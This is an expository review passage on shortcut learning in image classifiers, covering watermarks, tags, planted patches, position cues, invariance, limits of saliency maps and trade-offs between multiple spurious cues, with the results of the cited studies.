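Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that degrading the early training images can change which cues a network follows in natural photographs. They reviewed studies of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and turned the results into a training schedule. The network starts with blurred, weakly coloured images that lack low-contrast detail, and the images gradually become clearer. In one version, each pass through the data represents two months of life.

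On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version of the schedule that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version that most favoured shape reached a shape bias of 90%.

Contrast mattered more than blur, although earlier work had focused mostly on blur. A network trained with only the contrast part of the schedule had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that high-contrast parts of an image mostly preserve the object's overall structure, while low-contrast parts contain more of the texture. The order of the images also contributed to the effect, since the network gave fewer shape answers and more texture answers when the same degradations came in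 random order rather than the natural order.

These results come from the disputed conflict images, and the researchers chose the three versions of the schedule partly by their scores on those images. But the number of shape answers rose during training, so the higher score does not come only from fewer texture answers. Lu and colleagues also tested the models on scenes whose elements form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of these images, one trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and one trained on the most shape-oriented schedule in 36.2%. The version that favoured accuracy scored only 16.4%, despite its shape bias of nearly 70%.

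The findings of Park and colleagues do not contradict this, because the planted texture predicted the class perfectly and evidently remained visible in their degraded images. The developmental schedule removes much of the fine detail early in training, which should make natural textures less available while the network learns its first rules. It is not known whether the effect would survive later fine-tuning on images with a highly predictive texture.

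### When texture is the core feature

In some tasks, the classifier should use texture. A pathologist identifies tissue by the fine structure of its cells, and a piece of fabric may have no meaningful outline. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examines six such tasks, including classifying tissue slides, textiles, ground surfaces and satellite images. In these tasks the shortcut is coarse image content, such as shading and camera effects.

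The experiments use a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves represent gradual changes in brightness or colour, while high-frequency waves represent fine detail. The researchers removed different bands of frequencies from both the training and test images and trained a new network each time. They also removed single bands from the test images to see which ones a trained network depended on.

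Networks trained on the complete images depended mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. Removing those frequencies and retraining increased i.i.d. accuracy by up to 10%, though by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more. The original networks must therefore have underused the fine detail. Shortcuts rarely lower i.i.d. accuracy, since most help on images like those in the training set. The result resembles the experiments by Shah and colleagues in which networks relied on a simple cue instead of a more predictive complex one.

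The effect was larger when the test images differed from the training images. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of the original networks by up to 70%. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Blur, by contrast, did little harm to the original networks, which hardly used fine detail, but could harm the retrained ones because it damaged the detail they had learned to use.

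Frequency is only a rough substitute for texture, because sharp object outlines also contain high frequencies. This matters less for a close-up of fabric than for a galaxy, which the classifier has to recognise partly by its overall form. Still, these tasks show why a preference for shape can't be a general goal. Applying the Stylized-ImageNet method to tissue slides, for example, would replace the cell patterns needed for diagnosis with brushstrokes.

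## Symbol cues: watermarks, tags and marks in the corner

A photograph can carry marks unrelated to the object in it, such as a watermark, a date stamp or the name of an agency. These symbol cues cover a small part of the picture and look much the same wherever they appear. Unlike the water around a duck or the wrinkled skin of an elephant, a line of text in the corner of a horse photograph has no natural connection to the animal. If a mark predicts the label, it is usually because the pictures came from different sources, as with the metal tokens on X-rays, or because someone added the mark on purpose.

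Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour shapes that cover more pixels, so a symbol's small size should make it less available as a cue. But a symbol varies very little, so a detector for one small pattern may be enough to find a tag. Recognising horses takes a more complicated rule, because they differ in colour, pose and distance from the camera.

### The tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a short line of text near the edge. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both did well on this collection. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches from across a picture as a long list of numbers. The other was a pretrained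 deep neural network fine-tuned on the collection.

To find out which pixels mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's score for a class, f(x), and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that produced it. Each of the d pixels ends up with a share R, and the shares add up to the score:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

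A relevance map, a kind of saliency map, shows the shares as colours. For some tagged horse pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was, while the deep network's was brightest on the horse and rider.

The researchers then edited the pictures to check their reading of the maps. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". The second edit strengthens the evidence from the first, because image damage from cutting and filling could explain a lower "horse" score but not the Ferrari being classified as a horse.

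Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier needed other ways to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method that groups a classifier's relevance maps by similarity so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It found four groups for "horse". The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two highlighted the tag, one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

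SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. The deep network's good behaviour on horses therefore didn't guarantee good behaviour on other classes, and its pretraining on other images may have helped it with horses.

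### Chinese watermarks in ImageNet

Many pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have Chinese writing across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone who works there. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found this writing in the class's training pictures but not in its validation pictures, which researchers use for testing. A ResNet-50 labelled 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

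To measure reliance on the watermark, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W by printing a semi-transparent watermark across the middle of every validation picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. None of the factories used this text, so a network that responds to it is probably responding to the presence of this kind of writing, not its meaning.

The table gives results for some of the 19 models listed in the paper. The last column is based on ImageNet's 50 validation pictures of cartons, so each picture accounts for two percentage points.

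| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, trained on ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, trained on 3.6 billion images, then fine-tuned | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
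| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of all 19 | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The carton column is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Every model became better at recognising cartons when there was writing across the picture, even though the writing should make objects harder to recognise.

The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. If that average roughly matches the share of pictures it labelled "carton", wrong "carton" answers explain less than a third of the drop in accuracy. Some of the rest may come from the writing covering the object.

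A model can also rely on the watermark while keeping its overall accuracy. The MAE model lost only 3.5 points overall but gained 30 on cartons. Suppose the watermark adds 3 to the "carton" score. If "goldfish" is ahead of "carton" by 10, the prediction stays the same, but if "crate" is ahead by only 1, the prediction changes to "carton". A strong model may seldom mistake a goldfish for a carton and still depend on the watermark for pictures of boxes.

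CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels, but Li and colleagues found watermarked carton pictures in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some CLIP models. Carton sellers evidently put watermarks on pictures across the web, so a dataset much larger than ImageNet can contain the same correlation. None of the models in the table is newer than early 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

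In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for other classes that respond to Chinese writing. They added a random string of seven characters at a random place in each of 998 ImageNet pictures, making separate versions with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. For each class in 20 networks trained on ImageNet, they used the AUC to measure how well the class's score separated pictures with writing from pictures without it.

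Chinese writing had a much stronger effect than the other three kinds. In GoogLeNet, the scores of 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to it, and nearly all the networks had some sensitive classes. The sensitive classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", as well as "carton". The other kinds of writing had the most effect on classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is part of the object. For some classes, the Chinese characters lowered the score.

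A class can be sensitive without the network wrongly predicting it. Chinese writing might raise the "broom" score in nearly every picture without ever making it the highest. The result also does not show that ImageNet's broom pictures have watermarks, because all classes share the same internal features, and a watermark detector that developed for one class can affect the scores of others.

These shared features can also carry the problem into other tasks. Developers often keep a pretrained network's features fixed and train a new last layer on their own pictures. Bykov and colleagues did this with a DenseNet-161 and Caltech-256, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to Chinese writing made the new classifier much less sensitive to it. They could leave out up to 10% without a significant loss of accuracy, so the watermark detectors contributed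 little to accuracy on the new task.

### Marks planted on purpose

Experimenters who plant a mark control how well it predicts the label, as they do with planted textures. They can also train a classifier on unmarked pictures and compare the results.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, created Decoy MNIST by adding a 4 × 4 pixel grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit image. In the training images, the shade was 255 − 25 × digit, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random. They trained a small fully connected network.

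Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures to which they had added a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, about 2.4% of each picture. In one dataset the patch was always in the top left corner and its colour identified the class. In the other it was always red and its position identified the class. Every test picture had the same patch, an average of the training patches, so it gave no information about the label.

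| Planted mark | Accuracy when the mark matches the label | Accuracy when the mark is uninformative | Accuracy after training on unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square, shade by digit | 99.6% (training images) | 55% | 96% |
| Patch, colour by class | 100% | 10.3% | 77.4% |
| Patch, position by class | 100% | 10.0% | 77.4% |

On Decoy MNIST, a network that used only the shade would have scored about 10%. A score of 55% is consistent with following the shade in roughly half of the images and reading the digit in the rest. With the patches on CIFAR-10, accuracy was no better than guessing. The difference is probably partly because digits are easier to recognise than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Neighbouring digits also have similar shades, which makes the grey square harder to pick up than a bright patch.

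Duboudin and colleagues also tested several methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. Nam and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to images that conflict with the shortcut, scored 10.2% with coloured patches and 10.6% with located ones. This is unsurprising because no training image conflicted with the patch. The penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed against gradient starvation scored about the same, with 10.4% for coloured patches and 10.2% for located ones.

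The researchers then trained a second network to redraw each picture so that the classifier could no longer recognise it, while changing the picture as little as possible. This mostly erased the patch. A classifier trained on both the original and the redrawn pictures scored 78.9% with coloured patches and 75.6% with located ones, about the same as one trained on unmarked pictures. The marked pictures therefore contained nearly all the information needed to recognise the objects, but ordinary training had not used it.

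A network that relies on a patch may still encode the object, as many of the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied did. But in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) planted patch-like marks in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that a main cause of the lost accuracy was the forgetting of features unrelated to the mark. The marks affected deeper layers more when they appeared on every picture of a class than when they appeared on only some.

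In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to images from four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, at a different position for each class. They then tested three types of network with and without the patch. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy without it, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. All three relied more on the patch when trained at higher learning rates, and longer training increased this reliance.

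This ranking may partly reflect how well each type of network learns the original task. With the patch, accuracy was almost perfect, so the measured loss is roughly 100% minus the accuracy without the patch. Even the ResNet-18 that Duboudin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without patches would appear to lose about 23 points by this measure. Separating reliance on the patch from poor performance on the original task would require each network's accuracy after training on unmarked pictures.

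In a later version of the paper, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added transformers without positional encodings, the numbers that represent each tile's position in the picture. They describe these transformers as especially prone to the shortcut in the abstract but report the opposite in the results section, where the transformers perform similarly to convolutional networks. The results section is more plausible for a patch whose position identifies the class, because a transformer without positional encodings treats the tiles as an unordered collection and cannot determine where the white tile is.

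### Whether convolution rules out rules based on position

In the stars and moons problem, a fully connected network learned a position rule, but a convolutional network did not. Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network's design prevents it from taking this shortcut. However, the ResNet-18 in the located-patch experiment is convolutional, and the patches differed only in position.

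When an object moves, a convolutional network's filter outputs move with it, but their average or maximum over the whole picture should stay the same. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that this fails at the edges of the picture.

A filter that copies each pixel's left-hand neighbour moves a row of pixels one place to the right. If the row is black except for one white pixel at the right-hand edge, that pixel moves off the end and disappears. The maximum over the row is then 0, whereas it is 1 if the white pixel started anywhere else. The maximum was supposed to discard position, but it now depends on whether the white pixel started at the edge. After ten such layers, the white pixel disappears if it started in any of the last ten places, so deeper networks can detect position farther from the edge.

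Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far from the image edge a network can still detect position. They put a small photograph in the top left or bottom right of a black square and added a black border around the square. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with a border of 128 pixels. Every pixel in a standard ImageNet picture, 224 pixels wide, is closer to an edge than that, at most 112 pixels away.

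They also tested whether a network would use position when the task did not require it. Each image had a red block and a green block, and the label depended on which was on the left. In training, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. A second test set swapped these positions. They trained the same small convolutional network with four ways of handling the edges.

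| How filters treat the edge | Same positions as in training | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Filters stay entirely inside the picture | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Filters centre on every pixel, with zeros outside the picture | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Filters centre on every pixel, and the picture wraps around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Filters also centre beyond the edge, with zeros outside the picture | 89.7% | 89.7% |

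The second row shows zero padding, the usual arrangement, and this network relied almost entirely on position. The last two arrangements apply every part of the filter to every pixel, so the network cannot use position, and the swap made no difference. But those networks scored lower on the ordinary test, so choosing a network by i.i.d. accuracy would have favoured the shortcut here too.

Researchers disagree about how much zero padding contributes to a network's ability to encode position. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that position is much harder to recover from a VGG network without its padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, conclude that a lack of padding prevents networks from encoding position. But the network in the first row of the table had no padding and followed position almost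 perfectly. Without padding, filters pass over the outermost pixels fewer times than other pixels, and this difference also provides information about position.

Position may even be one of the easier cues for convolutional networks. *DiagViB-6* (2021), a benchmark that controls several properties of an image separately, tested whether networks trained to predict one property would use another as a shortcut. Networks trained to predict texture used all the other properties as shortcuts. Among those trained to predict position, only a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet used a shortcut, possibly because pretraining had led it to disregard position.

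Convolution therefore makes a network less likely to learn position rules in some tasks, but does not prevent it. In the stars and moons problem, the shapes were simple and easy to tell apart, so the network could classify them without using the edges. A red patch near the edge of a small CIFAR-10 picture is probably much easier for a network to use than the difference between a cat and a dog.

### Marks that a model cannot tell apart

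The networks that kept their accuracy after the swap did so because their output could not depend on position. Likewise, a model that gives the same output for a picture and its rotated copy cannot use a mark that indicates only the picture's orientation.

D'Ambruoso, Gramegna and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks*, tested shortcut learning on small simulated quantum circuits with 24 adjustable parameters. The 16-by-16-pixel images showed handwritten digits, artificial shapes, galaxies or red blood cells, all randomly rotated. Each task had two classes. Images in one class had a 2-by-2-pixel patch in one corner, and images in the other had it in the corner a quarter turn away.

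Two of their four models were invariant, which means that for each of the eight rotations and reflections g of a square picture x,

f(g·x) = f(x)

Suppose that galaxy images in two classes carry the same mark, but in different corners. A quarter turn moves the mark in a first-class image to the second class's corner, but a rotation-invariant model still gives the same output. The turn doesn't make the galaxy itself look unusual, because galaxies in the collection lie at random angles. A rotation-invariant model therefore can't use the mark's position to tell the classes apart, however it is trained.

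The two models that were not invariant were almost perfect when the mark matched the class and fell to chance when the researchers moved it at random. They were also close to chance on digits, galaxies and blood cells without the mark. Moving the mark did not affect the invariant models, and on images without the mark they remained well above the other two models for digits, shapes and blood cells.

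On the galaxies, however, removing the mark also lowered the invariant models' accuracy. The mark made up a fifth of each picture's total squared brightness, and removing it shifted the output by almost the same amount for both classes, so many galaxies crossed the boundary between the labels. Moving the boundary by the shift measured on the training pictures restored the accuracy. A drop in accuracy after removing a mark therefore does not by itself show that a model used the mark to tell the classes apart, and the patch experiments on ordinary networks should be read with the same caution.

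As a control, D'Ambruoso and colleagues marked one class with a bright patch in the centre and the other with patches in all four corners. No rotation or reflection turns one mark into the other. All four models learned this shortcut, and their accuracy fell to chance without it. Invariance protects a model only when the marks differ by a change the model ignores, so it does not protect against a watermark that appears on one class but not another.

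Invariance can also remove useful information. When the researchers kept all the digits upright, one model without invariance was more accurate than an invariant one, because stroke direction then helped identify the digit.

### Misleading words and planted triggers

Writing in a picture can also mislead a model through its meaning, which is different from a shortcut of this kind. For example, a model that connects pictures with text might call a cat a dog because someone has stuck the word "dog" on it. The stickers in the study by Mohammad and Younis worked this way. The carton watermark, by contrast, affected networks that had never learned to read, and its text has nothing to do with cartons. Changing the words while keeping their size, colour and place can help separate the two effects.

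Like a mark planted in an experiment, an attacker's trigger reliably accompanies a label in some of the training pictures. But the attacker chooses the trigger to control the model's answer later, and has a reason to keep it out of the pictures the developer will use for testing. A tag that entered through careless collection will often be in the test pictures too, where a search might find it.

### Finding a mark nobody suspects

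A saliency map explains a classifier's answer to one picture, so it can highlight a mark only if that picture contains it. This makes saliency maps a less general solution than the horse tag example can suggest. With tags on a fifth of the horse pictures, a random sample of ten would include no tagged pictures about 11% of the time. If only 1% had tags, a random sample of 50 would include none about 61% of the time. Saliency maps for every carton picture in ImageNet's validation set would reveal no watermarks, because none of those pictures has one.

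In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on models they knew had a shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and marked one class in each dataset with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the mark if adding it to pictures of other classes made the model predict the marked class more than 85% of the time. Normal models, trained for comparison, predicted that class less than 10% of the time when the mark was added.

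The researchers compared maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When a hand X-ray had the tag and the model relied on it, the maps from four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. So the maps could confirm that a model relied on a visible mark if someone already suspected it. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

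The maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. On tagged dog pictures, maps from models that did not rely on the tag scored between 0.73 and 0.81 against the ideal tag map, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for models that did. A bright tag on a map may therefore mean only that the tag is conspicuous, so the edits that Lapuschkin and colleagues made to the horse and car pictures are better evidence than their maps.

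Adebayo and colleagues conclude that when a picture lacks the tag, the maps do not reveal that a model relies on it. The maps did differ between models with and without the shortcut. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers describe as weak. But an engineer with a single model has no model without the shortcut to compare it with, and even a map that looked unusual would not show a tag that is absent from the picture. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations.

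Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three types of explanation, so explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious cues, the median fell to 2 with only one method, TCAV. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user names, such as "tag", so someone has to think of the concept first.

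SpRAy depends less on someone already suspecting a cue because it searches the maps of a whole dataset for unusual groups, which is how it found the blue padding. It still needs pictures that contain the mark, so to find the carton watermark one would have to run it on the training set. Ross and colleagues instead train a network, record which pixels its output is most sensitive to, and train a new one with a penalty for using those pixels. Repeating this gives several networks that use different evidence, and an expert can choose among them. In a toy problem with two valid rules, the first network used one rule, the second used the other, and the third had low accuracy because no rule was left.

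Vision transformers allow a more direct search, because an experimenter can leave out one tile at a time and record how much the score for the class falls. A large fall for a tile outside the object suggests a shortcut, even if nobody had thought of that mark. Researchers who applied this test to ImageNet found that reliance on such tiles varied greatly with the training method, even when the architecture was the same. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn et al., 2025) also searches transformers for shortcuts without labels for the cue. Kuhn et al. report that experts found the detected shortcuts meaningful and that removing them raised worst-group accuracy.

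Removing one tile at a time works best when the mark fits inside a single tile. A watermark across the middle of a picture covers several tiles, and if any one of them is enough to identify it, removing one may hardly change the score. The experimenter would then have to remove groups of tiles, but a picture of 196 tiles has 19,110 possible pairs and more than 1.2 million possible groups of three.

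## Images that contain several shortcut cues

A picture of a duck may have a lake behind the bird and a photographer's signature in the corner, and a network could use either cue or both. Experiments that vary only one cue cannot show which of the two the network will learn, or how its use of one changes when a developer removes the other.

### When every cue predicts the label perfectly

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on simple coloured shapes whose colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, so any one cue was enough for perfect accuracy. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 medium green ellipses and class 3 large blue triangles.

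The test images contained every combination of size, shape and colour. If the network puts a small blue ellipse in class 1, it used size. Choosing class 2 would mean it used shape, and class 3 would mean it used colour. The researchers scored each cue by how often the network's answers matched it. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

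A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer all scored close to 100% for colour. The ResNet also responded somewhat to size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs from different starting points gave similar results. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no single cue dominated. Those three cues could not fully explain the networks' accuracy on faces, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

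Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. They looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the images by each cue, and it needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Their argument resembles the volume hypothesis, that far more parameter settings produce simple rules than complex ones. To support this, they took networks that already used shape, disturbed their parameters and trained them again on the original images. As the disturbance grew, the networks increasingly switched to colour.

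Two unrelated rankings of four cues would agree completely 1 time in 24, so the match is suggestive but not conclusive. The order may also depend on how the researchers drew the cues. Colour might have ranked lower if they had used four similar shades of grey instead of white, red, green and blue, which are easy to tell apart.

In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested cues closer to backgrounds and textures. Each image is a grid of nine cells, one of which contains a handwritten digit. Each of seven cues matches the digit in 70% of the training images: the background colour, the digit's colour and position, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells.

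An ordinary convolutional network scored 42.0% on test images without these correlations. The seven cues were equally predictive, but the researchers did not control for how easily a network could use each one. The shape of the distracting objects affected the network's accuracy most, followed by texture. Position had little effect until the researchers added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, which suggests that position had been hard for the network to use.

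### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two shortcuts in more realistic pictures. Each picture shows a car in the centre, with a scene behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background and the object can each be urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or rural (a forest road, a cow). With two kinds each of car, background and object, there are eight groups.

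In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 10 of the 4,000 training pictures per class.

The researchers measure reliance on each cue by comparing accuracy on images with the training mix of cues to accuracy when the background, the object, or both conflict with the label. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on the training mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background conflicted, 11.2 when only the object did, and 69.2 when both did. Testing either cue alone would have made the problem look moderate, because the other cue usually still matched the correct label.

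Some methods need labels for the cue they are meant to remove. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in points, when the researchers supplied labels for only one cue.

| Training method | Labelled cue | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Lower the worst group's loss | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
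| Lower the worst group's loss | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Lower the worst group's loss | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Retrain the last layer | background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Retrain the last layer | object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Discard images until groups are equal | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Discard images until groups are equal | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

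Each method reduced the loss from the labelled cue and increased the loss from the other cue. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. The effect was largest for the method that discards images, but this method also had far fewer images to learn from. Equalising the groups for one cue leaves about 800 of the 8,000 training images, and equalising them for both leaves about 80. When trained on about 80 images, the method reached only 71.1% accuracy on the training mix.

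Methods that infer the groups from a network's early mistakes, such as EIIL, have a similar problem. When EIIL used a network trained for one pass, the final model's accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the background conflicted and 24.7 when the object did. With two passes, it fell by 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to networks learning the background first. After one pass, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two, both figures were about 71%. The explanation fits the one-pass result better than the two-pass result, since equal reliance on the two cues gives no obvious reason to correct mainly for the object.

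A simpler dataset shows the same reversal more starkly. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) introduced pictures of digits whose background has one colour on the left and another on the right. The left colour matches the digit more often than the right one does. De Moura Matos and colleagues list these accuracies for ordinary training and for the method of Nam and colleagues, which gives more weight to images that a first network finds difficult:

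| Test images | Ordinary training | Nam and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Both colours match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Only the right colour conflicts | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| Only the left colour conflicts | 30.3% | 98.6% |
| Both colours conflict | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The difficult images are probably those in which the left colour conflicts with the label. In most of them the right colour still matches the label, so giving these images more weight makes the right colour a better cue.

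### How one loss grows when the other shrinks

Suppose that a background and an object each match the label in 95% of the training pictures, and that the visible features of the car point to the right label in 90%. The three are independent once we know the label. The best classifier then adds up their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), counting each as positive if it points to the right label and negative if it points to the wrong one:

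score = ±2.20 (car) ± 2.94 ± 2.94 (object)

The classifier is right when the score is positive. If only the object conflicts, the background cancels it and the car decides the answer.

Suppose a developer pastes every car onto a random background. The background's weight falls to zero, leaving ±2.20 from the car and ±2.94 from the object. The classifier therefore follows the object whenever the two disagree.

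| Test pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy with random backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 100% | 100% |
| Only the background conflicts | 90% | 100% |
| Only the object conflicts | 90% | 0% |
| Both conflict | 0% | 0% |

The object's share of the total weight rose from 36% to 57%, but its weight stayed at 2.94. Accuracy fell because the background no longer offsets a misleading object.

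A cue's weight can also increase when another cue is randomised. If the background and object always agree in training, together they provide only as much evidence as one of them alone, and a simple classifier might give each a weight of 1.47. If the background is randomised, the object's weight doubles to 2.94. The accuracies in the table would be the same in both cases, so a larger loss on one cue does not show that the network has learned to use that cue more.

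Alavi (2026) proved a general version of the first case for linear classifiers in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Removing a cue can lower accuracy for some groups, but it never lowers worst-group accuracy if the edits leave the core feature intact. The UrbanCars results in the table fit this pattern. Whenever a method had labels for only one cue, the loss from the unlabelled cue grew but the loss when both cues conflicted shrank, so a developer who looked only at the worst group would have seen an improvement.

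Alavi also tested the theory on photographs of birds, with a background that matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. Randomising the background lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs where only the watermark conflicted with the label from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on photographs where only the background conflicted from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with neither cue randomised, 93.4% with only the background randomised, 85.8% with only the watermark and 98.2% with both.

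Several cues in the same image can also make one another harder to detect. When Alavi added eight cues to pictures of cats and dogs, changing one rarely changed the network's prediction because the others outweighed it. A search that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, whereas one that measured changes in the network's score found all eight.

Methods that address several cues together can reduce one shortcut without increasing another. Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each type of altered picture, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, the losses fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *MAVias*, used an image-tagging model and a language model to list features irrelevant to the label, then trained a network to depend less on them. The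 corresponding losses were 4.1, 2.4 and 6.7 points.

### Background, texture and watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet. They kept a ResNet-50's earlier layers fixed and retrained its last layer on pictures with random watermarks, altered textures or backgrounds from other classes. The watermark columns come from ImageNet-W, the texture column shows the change from ordinary to stylised pictures, and the background column is the gap defined for ImageNet-9.

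| Pictures used for the last layer | Accuracy | Change with watermark | Change on cartons | Change with altered texture | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | 5.3 |
| Altered textures | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | 5.7 |
| Random backgrounds | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, with separate last layers | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | 3.8 |

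Each change helped with the cue it targeted, but the texture and background changes made the network rely more on the watermark to recognise cartons. The researchers suggest that altering the texture can leave a watermark just as visible, or even more visible.

These increases are much less convincing than those on UrbanCars. The extra 6 points on cartons represent three of the 50 test pictures, and the largest increase in the background gap, about 0.5 points, represents about 19 of 4,050 pictures. Retraining only the last layer may also have limited the effect. A network trained entirely on Stylized-ImageNet gained 52 points on cartons and an ordinary network gained 40, but the difference is only six pictures.

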